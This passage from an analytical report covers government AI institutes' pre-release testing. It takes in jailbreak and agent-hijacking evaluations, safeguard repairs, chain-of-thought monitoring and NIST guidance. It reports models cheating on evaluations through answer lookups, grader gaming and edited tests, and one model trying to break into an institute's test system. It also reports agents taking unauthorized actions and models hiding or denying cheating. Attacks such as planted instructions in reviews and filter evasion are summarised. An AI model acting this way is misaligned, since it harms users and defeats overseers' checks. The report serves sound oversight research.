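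| Public bug bounty* | About 100,000 attempts, perhaps 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for particular tasks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs* | Five days adapting one attack, about five more seeking a universal one | One attack on a browser flaw and several on simpler tasks, none universal |
| 10a Labs* | About 20 hours | No successful jailbreak |
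| Unnamed partner | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |

The unnamed partner found that the model refused every harmful single request, even with 30 known jailbreaks, but UK AISI got it to answer such requests within a few hours by using a new jailbreak. The model's perfect score against old attacks evidently gave little protection against skilled testers.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the bounty hunters, though, because they had to complete whole tasks, couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after the filter blocked them, and couldn't connect highly automated tools to the model. UK AISI warned that the time it took doesn't measure how Fable 5's safeguards compare with others.

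Three weeks after Fable 5's release, Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it. That claim depends on the definition of "universal", because UK AISI's early attack worked on questions in several areas of hacking. Anthropic uses the term only for methods that unlock most or all hacking tasks, including long ones.

That June, the US center also took part in repairing the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around them to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. After learning of their report, the government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, on June 12. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then worked with the government to train a new filter, which blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, according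 to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The center tested the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on June 30.

This resembles the cycle of 2025, except that another company found the weakness, and Anthropic had far more reason to cooperate while its best models were offline. The new filter used in the repair also blocks more harmless programming requests. That drawback may be large relative to the benefit, since Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic says the center's researchers agree that its safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no score or number of attempts to support this.

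Anthropic promised more joint work after the episode. It offered US government partners earlier access to models and safeguards, and said its technical staff would work alongside government evaluators. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, credits only private organizations with outside testing of the model's cyber safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, tested the safeguards for about 74 hours and found no universal jailbreak.

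According to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic also declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards, before release. The reason isn't clear. UK AISI's containment failure that summer is a more likely explanation than the restriction of Mythos 5.1 to selected US organizations at the time, since UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 under a similar restriction. In that failure, agents took 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions, and Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations afterwards.

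OpenAI's published account of GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, follows a similar pattern. According to the account, four private red-teaming organizations and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio did the outside testing of the model's safeguards. The private red-teamers had often worked on several launches, could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, and sent their attacks to OpenAI so that it could fix the weaknesses. OpenAI's internal testers used the model's chain of thought and the company's confidential policies. UK AISI had worked in much the same way in 2025.

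The institutes may have continued testing. Developers may leave government work out of their system cards, especially if it is classified, and UK AISI published research on GPT-6 Astra's behavior in simulated supply-chain attacks later that month. But the September accounts suggest that the cycle of attack and repair has continued while the institutes' part in it has shrunk. Private firms can supply many of the same skills, and developers may find them easier to work with. Because these firms depend on developers for contracts, their findings are a weaker check on a company that wants to launch on time.

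## Joint work on how to measure AI systems

Government institutes publish their red-teaming methods, while private firms have little reason to because they sell theirs. Much of the institutes' joint research aims to improve how models are tested in general rather than to fix one product. The work began with two evaluations in late 2024.

### The joint evaluations of 2024

The US center, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), and UK AISI jointly tested two models before their release. US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, from November 2024, covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, from December, covers the same domains except safeguards.

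Anthropic and OpenAI each gave the institutes temporary access to an unreleased model. The institutes ran separate tests, advised each other on methods, and gave each company their findings before it launched the model. The National Security Agency and three other federal bodies also helped the US center test o1. Experts from two of these bodies read the model's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were.

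In most of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software described a task, the model proposed a command, and the software ran the command on an isolated computer and returned the result. This continued until the model finished or ran out of steps. Before the full test, staff ran the model on a smaller set of tasks, looked for faults that limited its performance, and adjusted the prompts and tools.

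The institutes compared Sonnet with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. When they tested o1, they also compared it with the upgraded Sonnet. The comparison models were all already public, so the scores gave some indication of how much risk a new release would add. If a new model is no better at hacking than one anybody can use, releasing it probably adds little risk.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
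|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, 40 public challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. On the US hacking test, Sonnet solved 13 of 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. The standard error of a score near one-third on a test of this size is about 7 percentage points, so these scores don't show which model is better. The lead of o1, which solved 18, is easier to believe because o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had.

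The table gives two figures for o1 at the apprentice level because the institutes published both. Their summary gives 36%, while the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46%, the same as the best comparison model. The lower figure is probably a copying error, because it matches Sonnet's score from November and the summary elsewhere calls o1 "the upgraded model", a phrase that fits Sonnet.

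The best comparison score at that level also rose from 29% in November to 46% in December, well above even the upgraded Sonnet's 36%. UK AISI may have compared a different set of models, allowed more attempts or improved its agents. Whatever the cause, scores from the two reports are not comparable.

In biology, the US center used LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without tools, Sonnet scored significantly below human experts in every category the center tested except reading tables. When the center gave it bioinformatics software, Sonnet beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Testing only without the software would have badly underestimated the model. UK AISI didn't publish its biology findings for either model.

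The safeguards results were clearer. In most cases, publicly available jailbreaks got past the version of Sonnet's built-in safeguards that the US center tested. UK AISI also found that it could routinely get past them.

In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned against treating the results as a sign that any model was safe to release. They tuned their agents mainly for Claude models, which could make Sonnet look better than its rivals. They also spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost, so a determined user might get more out of the model. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The institutes worked around this, but a version with better tool use might have scored higher.

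### How often an attacker can hijack an agent

In January 2025 the US center published its first experiments on agent hijacking, which again used the upgraded Sonnet. The model was public by then, and CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* doesn't credit Anthropic with any part in the work. UK AISI's red-teamers helped develop the attacks.

The center started from AgentDojo, an open-source test built by researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates four settings, each with its own data and tools: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In one travel task listed in UK AISI's *AgentDojo*, a user asks the agent to check a Paris hotel's reviews and book a room if the rating is above 4. An attacker could plant an instruction in one of those reviews, and the hijacking succeeds if the agent carries it out.

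The center's staff spent several days fixing bugs and adding more serious attacks. They gave the agent a command line on a simulated computer, then tried to make it download and run a program from an untrusted address. They also tried to make it send all the user's cloud files to a stranger, or email everyone the user was meeting that day a link the attacker might control. All three kinds of attack often worked. The center released its improved version as open-source code.

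NIST reported in March 2026 that the center had since built its own simulated workplace, copying the functions of Google Workspace from scratch and using language models to generate thousands of realistic files. This presumably makes the test harder to recognize, since a real employee's inbox would contain many ordinary emails alongside any with a suspicious instruction.

#### Adapted attacks

The new Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded only 11% of the time. The American and British red-teamers then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the office tasks to develop them and tasks they had set aside to test them. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

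As with Fable 5 and the 30 known jailbreaks, resistance to old attacks gave little protection against new ones aimed at the model's weaknesses. Setting some tasks aside was important because the red-teamers might otherwise have found tricks that worked only on the tasks they were working on. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the agent's environment.

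#### Repeated attempts

The center next took five malicious tasks and tried each attack 25 times, because a model may respond differently to the same input. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25.

The increase would have been much bigger if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success. With probability p of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.57 and n = 25, this is 1 − 0.43^25, which is less than one part in a billion short of 100%. A success rate of about 6% per attempt would have been enough to reach 80%.

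The calculation is wrong because it gives every scenario the same chance of success. Suppose an attack always works in 50 scenarios out of 100, never works in 20, and works 23% of the time in the other 30. The average success rate for one attempt is about 57%. After 25 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in all of those 30 scenarios but has still failed in the 20 where the attack never works, so the overall success rate is 80%. This invented example shows how both of the center's figures can be true.

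The scores for o1 on the US hacking test have the same pattern. o1 solved 35% of the challenges on an average attempt and 45% when it had ten attempts at each, although the formula predicts about 99%. Many of the challenges were too hard for it. The 99.9% estimate for ten attempts at hijacking ChatGPT Agent also assumes that the attempts are independent, so it would be too high if the attack reliably failed against some users.

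Repetition still makes a big difference to the scenarios in the middle. With one attempt per scenario, the agent would appear safe in 77% of those 30 scenarios, but an attacker who kept trying would succeed in nearly all of them. Real attackers can also change their wording after each failure, whereas the center's 25 attempts were identical.

An average can also hide differences in harm. The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The ransom attack rarely worked, but one success would do far more damage than many harmless emails. Running a malicious script was dangerous and likely to succeed, so it probably deserves attention first.

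### Measuring the effort an attack takes

Attackers who adapt their attacks usually find some weakness, so it is useful to know how hard they have to work. The center has built an automated system that measures this as the amount of searching needed before an attack works. The system uses an evolutionary search, which produces variations on an attack, keeps the more successful ones and varies them again.

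For example, the effort score distinguishes a model that the search beats after 20 attempts from one it beats after 2,000, whereas a pass-or-fail result would rate the two as equally weak. The score depends on the quality of the search, however, and a cleverer attacker might beat the second model in 50 attempts. NIST presents the system as the center's own work, and the center also uses it to compare American and Chinese models.

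A public competition can produce a wider range of attacks than a single search program. In early 2026, CAISI, UK AISI and several developers published a joint paper with Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack on every model.

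The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models, and more capable models weren't consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, but the reverse was much less common. An evaluator with little time might therefore do best to collect attacks on the most resistant model available and try them on the others.

Gray Swan hosted the contest, and the center helped design the analysis. In return, the center will receive data on the attacks, which it can use in its own tests. The center hasn't said what each developer did beyond taking part in the research.

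### Agents that cheat on tests

Hijacking tests cover attacks by outsiders, but an agent can also spoil a measurement by cheating. In December 2025 the US center, by then renamed CAISI, published a study of cheating in its past evaluations. The center used its own records. Developers contributed mainly indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already described models that rigged coding tests during training.

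Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators built it, in a way that invalidates the result. The model doesn't have to break a written rule or intend to deceive anyone.

They divide cheating into two kinds. In solution contamination, the model finds information that gives away the answer. For instance, GPT-5 searched the web for a walkthrough of a hacking challenge and submitted the secret string it found there. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. When the center asked GPT-4o to crash a server by exploiting a particular software flaw, the model instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding.

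#### How the center found it

The center had too many transcripts for people to read, so it gave them to three AI reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains the procedure:

1. Each reviewer received the transcript, the intended solution and a list of ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what to count and what to ignore.
2. The reviewer marked any suspected cheating, pointed to the relevant messages and gave its confidence from 1 to 10.
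3. The system averaged the reviewers' scores and reported cases with an average of at least 5.
4. People checked every reported case in which cheating had led to a successful result.

Staff began with reviewers that flagged too much, then refined their instructions. Giving the reviewers the intended solution helped a lot, because the secret string in a hacking challenge can be hidden in so many ways that an honest solution may look suspicious.

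#### How common it was

Successful cheating was rare on most tests. It occurred in 0.3% of runs on Cybench, the set of 40 hacking challenges from the 2024 evaluations. On SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair real software, models successfully cheated by looking up newer code in 0.1% of runs and by gaming the grader in 0.2%. The rate was higher, at 4.8%, on the center's private version of CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws. These figures are lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed cases.

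The averages combine models with different rates. All five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench came from OpenAI's o4-mini, in 1% of its attempts (5 of 498 tasks), with none from the four other models. The review found no case of the Claude 3.5 models looking up answers on Cybench, which is mildly reassuring about the 2024 scores.

Failed attempts were far more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, but none guessed correctly. Some edited the tests that would check their code, but this failed because the scoring system restored the original tests before checking it.

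#### What cheating does to a score

Even a low rate of cheating can matter if a test is hard. Suppose a model honestly completes 10 of 100 runs and cheats on five more. It scores 15% when it should score 10%. A rival that never cheats and completes 12 runs would rank below it, penalized for following the intended rules. The inflation can be larger when answers are easy to find. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* cites a finding by Scale AI that blocking access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many public benchmarks, reduced models' performance by about 15%.

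The center has since removed internet access from its coding tests. In hacking tests, it still lets models install software and visit approved sites, because a ban on all internet use could make a capable model look weak. It also rewrote unclear instructions. The old instructions for CVE-Bench didn't require the model to use the specified flaw, so GPT-4o hadn't clearly broken any rule by sending a flood of random data.

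Evaluators had also been running the same test under different conditions. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the center had allowed internet access on SWE-bench while others had not. The center discovered this only by reading transcripts others had posted. It therefore wants benchmark designers to state what a model may use and evaluators to share transcripts where they can.

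Later work has shown that the problem persists. In July 2026 UK AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that all the models it had studied sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests. The five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The American figures count successful cheating rather than attempts, so comparing them with this one doesn't show that cheating has become more common. UK AISI also found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

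One case was still alarming. UK AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing system. The attempt failed, but UK AISI acknowledged that it could have worked against a less secure system.

The two institutes have begun to pool their methods for reading transcripts. In 2026 they and other evaluators published a paper on how to build and check review tools. UK AISI and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source program for reviewing transcripts, and CAISI advised on its features, according to the center's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

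### From experiments to NIST guidance

NIST's main series of voluntary guidance on testing AI models and managing their risks has four documents.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Managing the risk that people misuse a model | Second public draft, January 2025; apparently never finished |
| AI 800-2 | Running automated benchmark tests | First public draft, January 2026; apparently still a draft |
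| AI 800-3 | Statistical methods for analyzing results | Published February 2026 |
| AI 800-4 | Problems in monitoring AI systems after release | Published March 2026 |

AI 800-1 is the only one of the four written mainly for developers. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft of July 2024, according to US AISI's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In the second draft, the center added appendices on evaluation methods, hacking, and chemical and biological misuse, and put more emphasis on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it. The institutes had used similar reasoning when they compared Sonnet and o1 with public models. Comments closed on March 15, 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing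 misuse risk* still lists the document as in consultation.

AI 800-2 is the most closely connected to the joint testing. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* attributes its recommendations partly to the center's experience evaluating models with leading American AI organizations. The center had also discussed good practice with companies and foreign institutes in San Diego in December 2025. So the center wrote the draft, drawing on developers' experience and comments.

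The recommendations address several weaknesses in the earlier tests. One recommendation is to put a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters, in the test files. If a model can reproduce the string, the files were probably in its training data. Another is to give each agent a fixed budget, for example 500,000 weighted tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), according to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026). In 2024 the institutes limited the number of messages but didn't allow for differences in cost, so an expensive model could use more computing power on the same task.

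Comments on AI 800-2 closed on March 31, 2026. In July, Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), written for an international network of government institutes, referred readers to the first draft of AI 800-2 for advice on testing agents.

AI 800-3 addresses the uncertainty in scores. In 2024 the institutes averaged a model's results and calculated a standard error from the variation between tasks. NIST's newer method estimates each question's difficulty as well as each model's ability. In a simple version, if p is the chance of a correct answer, log(p / (1 − p)) equals the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. Evaluators can then see when a model gets several very hard questions right, which a plain average would hide.

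NIST tested the method on 22 language models and three public benchmarks and found that it often measured the uncertainty more precisely. Developers had no evident role beyond making the models, and other evaluators could do similar work without special access.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sets out gaps and open questions about monitoring AI systems after release. It draws on three workshops with practitioners and a review of published research, both carried out in 2025. It is more of a research agenda than a set of instructions.

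NIST has therefore finished the two documents that analyze problems and left the two that recommend practices as drafts. Recommendations are harder to agree on, and the change of administration two months before comments closed on AI 800-1 probably added to the difficulty. But NIST can move faster. In October 2026 it joined the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent escapes its limits during training or testing. It had held a workshop on the subject only that May. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the guidance draws on the center's experience of testing frontier models, and a consortium group that works on containing agents gave feedback. One recommendation is to confirm that the agent is contained before letting it resume work.

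### A chemistry test with Scale AI

The center has also been developing tests with companies that specialize in evaluation. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the center, which began in February 2025. It has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm, such as how to carry out a synthesis. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that experts selected the questions and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Scale's research lead on the project worked alongside the center.

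Scale tested about 30 leading models. On average, they answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. Models often answered questions even after identifying them as potentially dangerous. They also didn't refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although the researchers had expected them to.

Scale is keeping the questions private, so outside chemists can't easily check whether they are good. The value of the result depends on the quality of the questions, because a refusal counts as a success only if the question was more dangerous than useful.

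### Monitoring models' written reasoning

The broadest collaboration with developers concerns monitoring a model's chain of thought, which is its written reasoning. In July 2025 researchers from UK AISI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organizations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which calls this monitoring a fragile opportunity for AI safety. A developer could lose it by training a model in a way that makes its reasoning less honest, or by designing one that reasons without words.

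Six of the listed authors worked at UK AISI, including Korbak, one of the two lead authors. None worked at the US center. The developers contributed their researchers' expertise and, by signing, some public commitment to the idea. The paper argues for further research and doesn't report a joint experiment.

To preserve this opportunity, developers first need a way to measure how easily a monitor can use a model's reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring legibility, which is whether a person can follow the written reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the reasoning includes everything needed to reach the answer. A model that solves a puzzle in clear English but leaves out the decisive step should score well on legibility and badly on coverage. Another language model assigns the scores using a standard prompt, so the test is easy enough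 to repeat before every release.

Good scores on puzzles may not carry over to misconduct. A model may have to write out its steps to solve a hard puzzle, but it may not need to write anything before looking up an answer. In its July 2026 study, UK AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to write, rarely produced any reasoning for the action in question. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

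When asked afterwards, models didn't consistently admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI concluded that neither method is reliable enough by itself. A monitor should therefore look at a model's actions as well as its reasoning.

Developers decide how much of this research outsiders can do. UK AISI had the raw reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but it didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had to leave those two models out of that part of the analysis. The institute's research partnership with Google DeepMind could help with Google DeepMind's models, and the two plan to publish joint reports.

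The institutes may not have long to study the reasoning that models write out as text. In September 2026, safety experts warned that the novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future agents harder to monitor, according to a Fortune report cited in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). If developers move more of a model's reasoning out of text, the institutes will have to study its internal workings instead. That would require much deeper access than OpenAI or Anthropic has reported giving them.

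## Who reviews and publishes the findings

The agreement that covers a finding affects who writes the public account, who checks it and who can hold it back. For example, a NIST scientist could find an error in a consortium test and a jailbreak for an unreleased model, which fall under different agreements. NIST would write up the error if it published the group's results, but the public would probably hear about the jailbreak only if the developer decided to describe it.

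### Routes to publication

The table shows the main routes. The US center's agreements with developers aren't public, so some entries on review and delay are inferences from who controls the text.

| Route | Who writes | Who reviews | Who can delay it | What is usually left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The consortium's collective results | NIST | Members, for proprietary information | NIST | Trade secrets and sensitive results on specific models |
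| Confidential feedback under an MOU | The US center | The developer and other agencies may see it | Nobody plans to publish it | Everything, as far as the public is concerned |
| A joint institute report | The institutes | The institutes; in 2024 developers saw the findings before launch | Either institute | Secret test questions, and sometimes a whole subject such as biology |
| A system card or blog post | The developer | The developer, perhaps with comments from the institute | The developer | Many of the numbers, and often the flaws it hasn't repaired |
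| NIST guidance | NIST | Anyone, through public comment | NIST and the administration | Most results on particular companies' models |

Other government agencies can still receive results that the center and a developer share confidentially under an MOU. NIST's March 2026 slides list distributing findings to national security agencies as a goal of the TRAINS Taskforce. For example, an official at the National Security Agency might learn within days that a model is very good at breaking into hospital networks, while the hospitals' security staff might never find out.

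Guidance is the most open route but reveals the least about particular products. Anyone can comment on NIST's draft on measuring uplift, for example, and NIST can use such documents to share lessons from confidential tests with the public. If the center found that several models became much more dangerous when testers gave them better tools, NIST could advise all evaluators to use good tools. Readers would learn how to test the next model but not which current ones had caused concern.

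A partner that helps the center build a test may also announce the results. Scale AI itself released the DualChem chemistry benchmark, and the company's research lead and head of policy explained the findings to FedScoop.

### How clause 4.5 works

Clause 4.5 of the consortium's December 2023 contract requires members to keep their results confidential until NIST has published the group's collective findings, after which they may publish their own. Members get 30 days to check NIST's draft for proprietary information.

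Suppose two members, a university and a startup, discover on March 1, 2027 that a popular chemistry test has the wrong answer marked as correct for 40 of its 500 questions. A chemist who answered every question correctly would score only 92%. The two members tell NIST, which combines their finding with other members' work and sends out a draft on June 1 for members to check by July 1. The startup sees that an appendix describes the unreleased program it used to find the errors. It had marked that design as proprietary, so it asks NIST to remove the description. NIST does so and publishes on August 2. The university can then post its own paper with the full list of faulty questions.

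The university and the startup have withheld the finding for 154 days, and the members' review took only 30 of them. In the meantime, developers may have continued to quote scores from a test that marks right answers wrong. Five months is a long time to wait to report an error as simple as a wrong answer key, although the delay means other members can catch mistakes in the finding and no company can rush out the part that makes its product look good.

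The members' right of review is narrow, which is one of the clause's better features. If the company that wrote the chemistry test also belonged to the consortium, it could use the review to ask NIST to remove a trade secret from the draft, but not to remove the conclusion that 40 answers were wrong.

#### If NIST never publishes

The 30-day limit applies to members, not to NIST. Read literally, the clause would keep the university silent until NIST published something. The consortium seems to have done little for some time before its 2026 relaunch, so a member with a finding from the first year might have waited a long time for a collective report.

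The university could ask NIST for permission to publish early, and NIST would have little reason to refuse if it had dropped the project. The university could also leave the consortium on 30 days' notice, but that would help only if its duty of confidentiality ended with its membership. Research contracts commonly keep such duties in force after a partner leaves, so a cautious lawyer would want NIST's written consent. Without it, the university's remaining option would be to repeat the work outside the consortium with its own staff and data. That might take a week for a faulty answer key, but it could be impossible for an experiment that relied on another member's private data.

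NIST gives the current contract template only to qualifying applicants, so outsiders can't easily check whether the 2026 amendment changed clause 4.5. NIST has disclosed that the amendment restricts what members may say about the consortium to a fixed paragraph. A scientific paper normally explains where its data came from and who took part, so the university might have the right to publish its results under clause 4.5 and still need clearance to describe the project that produced them. For opinion articles, according to NIST, the consortium's staff coordinate the clearance with its "PAO", presumably the public affairs office. A press office can reasonably check whether an article misuses NIST's name, but it is poorly placed to judge whether a criticism of a test is correct.

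NIST could fix most of this with a deadline. If it hadn't published within, say, six months of receiving a result, members could publish after the usual 30-day check for proprietary information. The university in the example would then know in March that it could publish by early October at the latest.

### September 2025: the companies publish first

In the best-documented case of joint testing, the companies published first. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their accounts of the institutes' red-teaming on September 12, 2025. AISI welcomed the posts the same day and directed readers to the companies' websites. NIST followed on September 25 with a three-paragraph notice that also referred readers to the companies' posts for details.

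Neither institute's notice described any flaws. Even UK AISI's favorable verdict on OpenAI's biological safeguards appeared in OpenAI's post, not in the institute's notice. UK AISI had probably seen the post before recommending it, so there is no reason to think OpenAI misreported the verdict. But readers can't tell whether the institute attached any reservations.

The amount of detail Anthropic's post gave about each flaw seems to have depended on whether the company had fixed it. Testers had found they could get past an early filter by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material. Anthropic had patched this weakness and described it plainly enough for other companies to check their own filters for it. Anthropic was still working to counter the universal jailbreak from the testers' automated system, and gave no such detail about it. Withholding that detail was sensible,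 but Anthropic also gave no success rates for the flaws it had already fixed, which would have been of little use to criminals by then.

### Institute findings in system cards

A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities, risks and tests, usually at launch. The 2026 cards differ widely in how they cover government testing. Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 included interim findings from UK AISI, while the September accounts of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra named only private organizations as outside testers of safeguards.

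The Fable 5 card shows that a developer will sometimes publish a weakness it hasn't repaired, here a jailbreak that UK AISI was still improving. The card gave readers a rough idea of how much skilled effort the safeguards could withstand, without explaining how to carry out the attack. But a card describes a model at one point in time, so readers couldn't learn from this one whether the jailbreak ever became reliable on long tasks.

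When a card doesn't mention an institute, readers can't tell whether the institute never received the model or tested it and found something too sensitive to print. According to Ticong, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that UK AISI had missed the pre-release test of Mythos 5.1, which is how the public found out. A standard line in every card could prevent this confusion by naming each government institute that tested the model, with the dates and level of access, or stating that none did. A developer could fill it in without revealing any results.

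### Full public reports on Chinese models

The US center writes much more openly about Chinese models. On September 30, 2025, five days after the short notice about OpenAI and Anthropic, it published a long evaluation of DeepSeek's models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's planted instructions as agents built on leading American models.

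The announcement was openly political. In it, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted. The White House had told the center to publish evaluations of Chinese models, so its scientists had permission to publish and an audience that hoped for a particular answer.

Even so, the later reports contain results that the administration can't have wanted.

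| Model and date of report | Less favorable to the Chinese model | More favorable to it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind the leading American models | Cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Never refused in ten tasks that required building a software attack | None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it |
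| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models | Completed the whole attack once in ten attempts |

In its first DeepSeek report, the center found that an American model of similar ability cost 35% less. Seven months later, it reported that DeepSeek was now cheaper on most of the center's benchmarks. Its decision to publish that result is evidence that it does not produce only propaganda.

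#### What outsiders can do with a full report

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives the model's score on each benchmark, the computing budgets and the formula for combining the scores, so readers can check what the headline result means. CAISI estimated the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and V4 Pro's at 800. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so the 460-point gap multiplies them by about 14. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

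Readers can also see how much the result depends on the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on the three mathematics benchmarks, close to GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs into other languages, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. The center weighted five subjects equally, and an index with more mathematics would show a smaller gap. NIST reports that the center chose the benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes it less likely that the center picked them to favor a particular outcome.

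Others used this openness to dispute the center's findings. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted the center's picture of a widening gap with an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in which the gap stays fairly steady. It also suggested that the center probably has a political agenda. Neither index settles the matter, because they combine different tests. But scientific disputes should happen this way, and they can't when the results stay in a confidential memo.

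CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the model's capabilities, safeguards and security in 21 pages. The center explains that it downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers, so its security results may not match those of Z.ai's own service. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

Publication also lets readers find small inconsistencies. That report gives GLM-5.2 21.4%, with an uncertainty of 0.9 points, on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, from the same month, gives the same model 24%. The institutes may have used different settings or a different number of runs. The difference doesn't change the ranking, but someone comparing two models three points apart would want to know why the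 scores differ.

The institutes can also publish quickly when they don't need a developer's agreement. They published their assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, a week after Moonshot AI released the model and before its weights were due to be released. The assessment covered only a few tests and the institutes labeled it preliminary, which seems a good way to make early results useful.

#### How much the center publishes about American models

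NIST said the center had completed "more than 40 such evaluations" by May 5, 2026. By then, the center had published at least five reports on particular models or model families. Two were joint reports with UK AISI from late 2024, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The other three covered the first DeepSeek models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (in a December 2025 report) and DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

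The share of evaluations with full public reports was probably lower than five out of 40, or about one in eight. NIST mentioned the 40 evaluations just after describing its agreements with developers, and its use of the word "such" suggests that it was counting only work done under those agreements. The center has announced no agreement with DeepSeek or Moonshot. If evaluations of those companies' models don't count, the public had full reports on about two of the 40, or 5%, both from before the change of administration. This estimate is rough because NIST may count several rounds of testing on one model as several evaluations.

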